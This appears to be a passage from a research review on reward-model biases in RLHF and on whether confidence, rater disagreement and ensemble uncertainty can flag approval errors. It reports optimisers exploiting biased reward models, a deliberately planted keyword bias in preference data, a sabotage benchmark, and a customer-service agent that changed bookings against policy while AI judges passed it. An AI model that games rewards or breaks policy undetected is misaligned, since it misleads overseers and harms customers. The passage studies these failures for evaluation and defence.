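Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. Shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to recall and reason, which would lower accuracy even without a rise in confidence. Training with a length penalty but no reward model would help to separate these explanations.

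The link between length and sycophancy could cause the same trouble. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues had used, and found that responses siding with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalising length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not measurably change in Lamparth and colleagues' training runs.

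They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule this out, even if the developer knows the true value of every response in the set, because the outcome depends on what the policy tends to write. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three kinds of response: careful ones with a true value of 1 and a score of 1, padded ones with a value of 0 and a score of 3, and bluffs with a value of −1 and a score of 2. The developer removes the bonus for padding, so padded responses score 0, and then optimises with λ = 2 in the exponential weighting used earlier.

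| Starting policy | Bluffs before repair | Bluffs after repair | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% careful, 19.9% padded, 0.1% bluffs | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.07 → 0.95 |
| 60% careful, 20% padded, 20% bluffs | 11% | 70% | −0.07 → −0.42 |

Both rows use the same reward model and the same repair, so any benchmark of fixed responses will score the repaired model the same in both. But the repair greatly improves one policy and makes the other much worse. A developer can detect this difference by measuring the trained policies directly, provided the measurements include bluffing.

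A repair can also look complete on average when it isn't. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between score and length. Over a whole set of everyday requests, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But an optimiser compares responses to the same request, so the correlation within requests is the one that matters. Within requests, all four of the strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before, in the opposite direction. On school mathematics, all five models tested ended up favouring longer responses.

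None of the 30 published repair methods surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it to another feature. Five lowered true value in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the trained policy, but their effects on other features were not reported. The remaining thirteen were published without any measure of the trained policy's true value. Some of those repairs may work perfectly well despite the missing evidence.

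*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by correcting several biases at once and choosing which to correct for each dataset. A typical reward model calculates its score in a final layer, as a weighted sum of internal features. BiasReducer learns which direction in that layer corresponds to each attribute on a prepared list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and changes the weights so that the score depends less on that attribute. It chooses the size of each change to alter scores as much as possible while keeping any loss of accuracy on ordinary preferences within a set limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies the top few corrections. This requires no retraining of the reward model and no preference labels for the new dataset.

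Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, which contains only pairs where people chose the response with the less attractive style. The largest gain on Arena-StyleConflict took one model from 20% to 56%. Gains on this set should be interpreted carefully. Favouring attractive style lowers a reward model's score there, even if the model has correctly learned that people usually favour it too, so weakening that preference will always look like progress.

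Liu and colleagues did optimise against an edited reward model, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting responses less padded and less sycophantic than those from the original reward model, and about as good overall. This is closer to what Lamparth and colleagues ask for than most of the work in their survey, and correcting several attributes together removes some of the obvious ways to exploit the reward model. But ratings of padding, sycophancy and general quality could miss a rise in unwarranted confidence or a fall in factual accuracy, the problems that the length penalty caused. The optimiser can also still exploit any attribute that wasn't corrected.

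Choosing corrections without knowing which responses are better risks removing a useful signal. On a set of hard problems, scores may follow length closely because the longer solutions are the complete ones, and the method cannot distinguish this from a bias toward padding. Checking a correction against a few hundred known answers from the new dataset would show whether it had removed a bias or a useful signal. To test directly for substitution, one could repeat the length-penalty experiment with BiasReducer in place of the penalty and see whether confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stay the same.

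## Whether confidence, disagreement and uncertainty can flag the errors

A developer who can get known answers for only a few hundred inputs has to choose which inputs to check. Three signals are easy to collect from approval data, namely how sure raters say they are, how much they disagree, and how much several reward models' scores differ for the same response. Any of these would help with the choice if it ranked the inputs where approval is wrong above the rest.

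### Ranking errors and being calibrated

The usual measure of such a ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

Suppose a rater judges five answers and gets two wrong. The rater was 60% and 90% sure of the wrong verdicts, and 70%, 80% and 95% sure of the right ones. There are six ways to pair a wrong verdict with a right one. The wrong verdict has the lower confidence in four of them, so low confidence has an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67, as a flag for errors.

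Calibration is different from what AUROC measures. A rater is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that 70% of the verdicts they give with 70% confidence are correct. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for right and wrong verdicts. Someone who reports 99% on every right verdict and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, but their confidence has an AUROC of 1.

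Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make a signal look better than it is. Suppose a rater gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 50 of 100 hard ones, and reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one. Over all 200 questions the AUROC is 0.74, but within either group it is 0.5. A developer could use the rater's confidence to find the hard questions, but not to find the wrong answers among them.

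A signal with a modest AUROC only modestly reduces the checking needed to find errors. Suppose 10% of verdicts are wrong, and the signal's values for right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width. A developer who checks the 10% of verdicts that the signal ranks as most doubtful finds about 20% of the errors if the AUROC is 0.64, 29% if it is 0.73 and 56% if it is 0.9. A random check of the same size would find about 10%.

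### People and a model on the same items

Shi and colleagues tested several of these signals against reference answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people judged each item without help, another three judged it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

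Unaided people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%, but they often failed on different items. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Errors were also less correlated between people and a model (about 0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

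The researchers then tried to choose the better source for each item automatically, which they call routing. One rule took the answer given with more confidence. Another used people's answer when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used both confidence scores to predict whether each source was right. The table gives results for unaided people and Sonnet on the 3,163 items not used to fit the rules.

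| Task (dataset) | People | Sonnet | Best routing rule | Right source every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| Which of two replies a user preferred (Attune) | 46.1% | 53.4% | 53.2% | 70.4% |
| Whether a household robot should refuse a task (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
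| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Questions that need web searches (FACTS) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 91.4% |
| Sabotage by an agent (SHADE-Arena) | 61.0% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| All | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

Routing gained about 1 point overall out of the 12 available. Across all 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, rescaling method and human–model pairing, even the best rule averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. This comparison is demanding because the better source can differ from one dataset to the next. On SafeAgentBench, for example, routing beat Sonnet but did worse than simply asking people. But the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which overstates routing's performance.

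The main problem was that the signals ranked errors poorly. Agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of 0.64. The models' stated confidence was somewhat better, at 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration over the pooled items, but within individual datasets the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 14 to 18 percentage points.

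Disagreement between people and the model is another possible warning. People got 37.5% of all items wrong, made up of 15.5% that Sonnet got right and 22% that it also got wrong. So even a developer who checked every item that just one of them got right would find only about 41% of people's errors. That would mean checking 28% of all items, and people were right on nearly half of those. This flag has an AUROC of about 0.6, no better than the raters' agreement with one another.

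### Why the signals missed errors

Many errors occurred when the raters all agreed with each other and the model gave the same answer every time. In 39 cases involving unsafe household tasks, all the raters correctly refused and Sonnet wrongly accepted in all five of its attempts. Both sides looked fully certain, so the rule, which broke ties in the model's favour, chose Sonnet's wrong answer. Raters could also agree on a wrong answer. On some puzzles, two of the three answered "unknown, unknown, unknown", and the rule chose that over a correct answer that the model had given less consistently.

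Shi and colleagues examined this more closely with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on items from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. On the sabotage task, the model gave the same verdict all five times on 62% of items, but its consistency predicted whether a verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.56. A predictor given the correctness of the model's other four verdicts on the same item reached 0.90, so most errors came from the model repeatedly misjudging particular items rather than from random variation. Sampling the model more often would have measured its consistency more precisely without revealing those errors.

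They also trained a version of this model to predict whether people would answer an item correctly, which comes closest to mapping human unreliability directly. Its AUROC within datasets averaged 0.61. It did little better than chance on knowledge and reading questions (0.52) and somewhat better on safety questions (0.65). The researchers had only a few hundred training items from that collection, so a model trained on more human verdicts with known answers might do better.

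The number of options Sonnet marked true would have predicted whether Sonnet or people were right much better than confidence did. Each CulturalBench question has four options that a judge must mark true or false, and usually only one is true. On questions that either Sonnet or people got right, but not both, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 when Sonnet marked several options true. When it marked just one, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20. But the researchers found this pattern by looking at the reference answers, and it is partly a quirk of how the dataset was built.

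People's accuracy also varied by domain. On reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, people correctly judged 31 honest messages that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the opposite mistake only twice. They did much worse on bias and fairness. The researchers also wrote rules for choosing a source, based on patterns in Xu and colleagues' study. A language model that applied these rules after reading only the question did no better overall than AI alone. Evidence about where people do well on one set of tasks may therefore transfer poorly to another.

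### AI help makes human errors look more like the model's

One kind of help showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument, in random order and without the model's confidence. The other used Gemini to split the task into smaller questions, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

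Accuracy changed much more on the items that the models got wrong, falling from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet's list and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's questions. On the items that the models got right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points respectively. By the same arithmetic as before, disagreement with Sonnet would now reveal about 28% of people's errors instead of 41%. A developer who gives raters this kind of help and then uses the same model to check them is partly checking the model against itself.

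Even when the list of answers included a correct one, raters picking from it rarely chose that answer if Sonnet preferred a wrong one. They did so only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. On CulturalBench, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Raters' confidence did not reliably show when they were wrong. In one deception item, three unaided raters were right, with confidence of 75%, 75% and 50%. Three others saw Sonnet's list and were all wrong, but they were less confident on average (50%, 25% and 50%), so checking doubtful verdicts might have caught the error. In an item about which reply a user preferred, unaided raters were right with 50% confidence each, while those who saw the list were wrong with equal or higher confidence (50%, 50% and 100%).

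This contrasts with the result of Xu and colleagues, who found no fall in accuracy on the model's errors when they showed people its top two answers. They tested only items where the model was unsure, whereas Shi and colleagues included its confident mistakes. The comparison is also less secure than it looks, for several reasons:

- The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed.
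- They tested each kind of help with only one model, which makes it impossible to separate the two.
- The standalone models could search the web on FACTS and CulturalBench, but the assistants could not. That may explain much of the 26-point fall on FACTS with Sonnet's list.
- Some reference answers are doubtful. Attune's raters did not see the earlier conversation that the original users had seen, and at least one SHADE-Arena record with an innocent label did contain the leak that the model had described.

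The researchers also caught two of their own errors. Leftover data had given some unaided panels about seven raters per question instead of three, which made unaided people look better. On CulturalBench, their software had discarded 26% of unaided answers because of formatting, but almost none of the answers given with Gemini's help, which were in a stricter format. Fixing this removed most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset. The researchers have not released the ratings, so others can't check the rest of the analysis.

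### Doubt in a reward model

Reward models can also produce warnings without taking extra human time. The simplest approach is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points or settings, and treat the spread of their scores as a sign of doubt. Scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for a response suggest that the data are enough to determine its score, while scores of 0.4, 2.0 and 3.6 suggest that they aren't. Another version uses less computation by running a single model several times with different random parts switched off.

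Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one model to predict a range for each response instead of a single score. They adjust the width of the ranges on held-out ratings so that, for example, at least 90% of new ratings from the same source should fall inside. During training, a response with a wide range has less influence:

weight = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this score)

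The noise variance comes from the width of the response's range. The signal variance is the variance of scores across a group of responses to the same request, minus their average noise variance.

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and the four answers in the group average 9. Training rewards each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group average, so the good answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Suppose, with invented figures, that the padded answer's score has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1. Down-weighting the noisy score by the formulas cuts the padded answer's reward to about +0.40. But the good answer's reward also drops, to about −0.22, because the average of 9 still includes the noisy score at full weight, so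 training would still discourage the good answer.

To test how well their ranges pick out accurate predictions, Pan and colleagues took the half of each test set with the narrowest ranges and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained. On HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses, it explained 54%, compared with 40% for an ensemble and 36% for a random half. The method also came first on two other datasets. They report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments only predict existing ratings and do not train a policy. The held-out ratings also come from the same source as the training data, whereas optimisation moves a policy away from that source.

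A narrow range means only that the model can predict the rating, which may still be wrong. If nearly all raters overrate a certain kind of answer, the range will be narrow but too high.

### When raters differ in reliability

Another approach allows for the possibility that some raters are better than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add a reliability factor s to the standard formula:

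P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−s[r(A) − r(B)])

Here s, the rater's reliability, depends on facts about the rater, such as education or age. A rater with s = 0 picks at random, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse answer. The standard method sets s to 1 for everyone. This method instead estimates s and the rewards together, then gives a confidence interval for each reward.

Developers can use these intervals in best-of-n sampling by picking the response with the highest lower bound. If one response scores 2.0 ± 0.2 and another 2.4 ± 0.9, the ordinary rule picks the second, while the cautious rule picks the first because its lower bound is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the second. The researchers prove that the expected loss from the cautious rule shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons in the training data.

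Comparisons alone cannot show whether raters are reliable or systematically reversed, because both can produce the same 60:40 split. Liu and colleagues' proof rules out reversals by assuming that part of the reliability function is known in advance. The method can then discount less reliable groups of raters, but if the assumption is wrong because every group shares a mistake, more data will shrink the interval around the wrong reward.

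### Choosing where to ask

Uncertainty can also guide the collection of new feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies simulated robots that must learn to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The method groups similar situations and asks a person about a few from each group. It then asks more about the groups where the latest answers most contradicted what the robot had learned. It also chooses which kind of feedback to request, such as approval, a correction or a demonstration, by weighing the expected information against the effort and the chance of a reply.

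This made learning more efficient in Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, but they assume that human feedback is always accurate, so their method finds places where the robot has misunderstood the person. A developer could look for places where people are wrong by keeping the method but replacing the person's answers with independent checks.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of request, and approval is wrong 40% of the time on one of them and 5% of the time on the rest. Five checks on each kind would find about two contradictions in the bad kind and about one for every four of the other kinds. The developer could then spend the remaining checks on the few kinds with contradictions. About 8% of the time, the five checks would find no contradictions in the bad kind, so each kind needs a few more checks later.

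### Errors that look certain

Ensembles and intervals detect when there are too few comparisons of a certain kind and when comparisons conflict. An error that all raters share causes neither problem. If 70% of raters prefer the £100 answer to the coat question, every reward model in a well-trained ensemble will learn to score it about 0.85 higher than the correct answer. The error looks more certain as more raters share it. If 95% prefer the £100 answer, the models will all learn a gap of about 2.9 and the raters will hardly disagree.

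Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026) deliberately created a pattern of this kind. They trained a policy so that, when a request contained the words "can you", about half its responses were good and repeatedly mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses by quality. Only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only the loser did in 0.1%. Twenty human raters produced a similar imbalance (36% against 1.3%).

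The raters made no mistake here, because the responses with the keyword were better. In a separate test with matched content, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword 79% of the time. The error belongs to the modelling gap because the pairs don't record why a response won. But it is hard to detect with the warning signals for the same reason as an error that all raters share, which is that one misleading pattern runs through all the data.

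The researchers tested nine sources of reward on 1,000 pairs of responses with similar content, only one of which contained the keyword in each pair. The table shows eight of the nine sources. InfoRM, WARM and RRM are methods for making reward models more robust. The last four in the table are public reward models that other teams trained on other data.

| Reward model | Preference data | Favoured the keyword |
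|---|---|---|
| Standard | Biased pairs | 76.9% |
| InfoRM | Biased pairs | 87.0% |
| WARM | Biased pairs | 96.8% |
| RRM | Biased pairs, with extra pairs made by mixing responses | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward | Other data | 24.2% |
| SARM | Other data | 13.8% |
| URM | Other data | 12.9% |
| QRM | Other data | 30.3% |

WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, had the strongest bias. Averaging may remove the differences between models and keep what they share, which would explain this result, but one test can't establish the cause. Disagreement between models trained on the same data would also be a weak warning. If the models' choices were independent from pair to pair, the standard model would disagree with WARM on about 25% of these pairs and with Skywork-Reward on about 64%.

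A developer who wants disagreement to reveal errors should therefore compare reward models that learned from different raters and different responses. Varying the underlying language model also helps, because reward models inherit some of its biases.

Even an outside model may not reveal a bias in what the policy actually writes. When Hahm and colleagues used the four outside models for best-of-n sampling, the keyword still became more common as n grew. These models didn't favour the keyword itself, but they correctly gave higher scores to the better responses, which happened to contain it. Their scores on the policy's own output would therefore mostly have agreed with those of the biased models. The bias showed up only in the matched pairs, which someone could make only after suspecting the keyword.

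The researchers also tried to detect the pattern without knowing the keyword. They drew 512 responses to each of 200 requests and tested whether the responses fell into two groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 requests for the altered policy and only 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged requests was "can you". The test was weaker at identifying individual affected requests, with an AUROC of 0.74, and 28 of the 50 flags were false alarms. It also relies on a sharp split between good and bad responses that the researchers had built in. They leave open whether such a pattern arises in normal training.

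### An AI judge that passes almost everything

A judge from a separate source helps little if it rarely rejects anything. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings or retail orders. A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, read each transcript and decided whether the agent had handled the request properly. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the model's verdicts, and Im weighted these to represent the whole set.

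The AI judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. The people failed about 43% of conversations, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those. When asked twice about the same conversation, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a developer who used self-agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted it almost completely.

Suppose a developer uses this judge to check 1,000 responses that people approved, of which 200 are bad. At the rates above, it would flag about 15 of the bad responses and about 25 of the good ones. It would miss the other 185 bad responses even if its errors were independent of the raters'. A second source needs to catch a fair share of the bad responses as well as make different mistakes from the first, and its overall rate of agreement with people doesn't measure either.

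A stronger judge, gpt-5.6 Sol, wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. When Im added the company's policy document to the judge's instructions, it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. The same document made almost no difference to gpt-4.1-mini. The direction of a judge's errors can also change with the task, as it did when Sonnet labelled honest trading reports as deceptive. Developers need to measure both kinds of error for the judge, instructions and task they use.

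The clearest failures were 11 conversations in which the agent changed a customer's data against the rules, for example by cancelling a booking that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The gpt-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, probably because the conversations read smoothly, and the stronger judge passed 6 when it didn't have the policy document. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the database had changed.

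The program had two advantages over the AI judges. It checked the database instead of the conversation, and someone had specified in advance which tasks called for a change. It did less well on other errors. The annotators, Im and a colleague at the same organisation, found 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data, and the program caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to make a change but got the content or the timing wrong.
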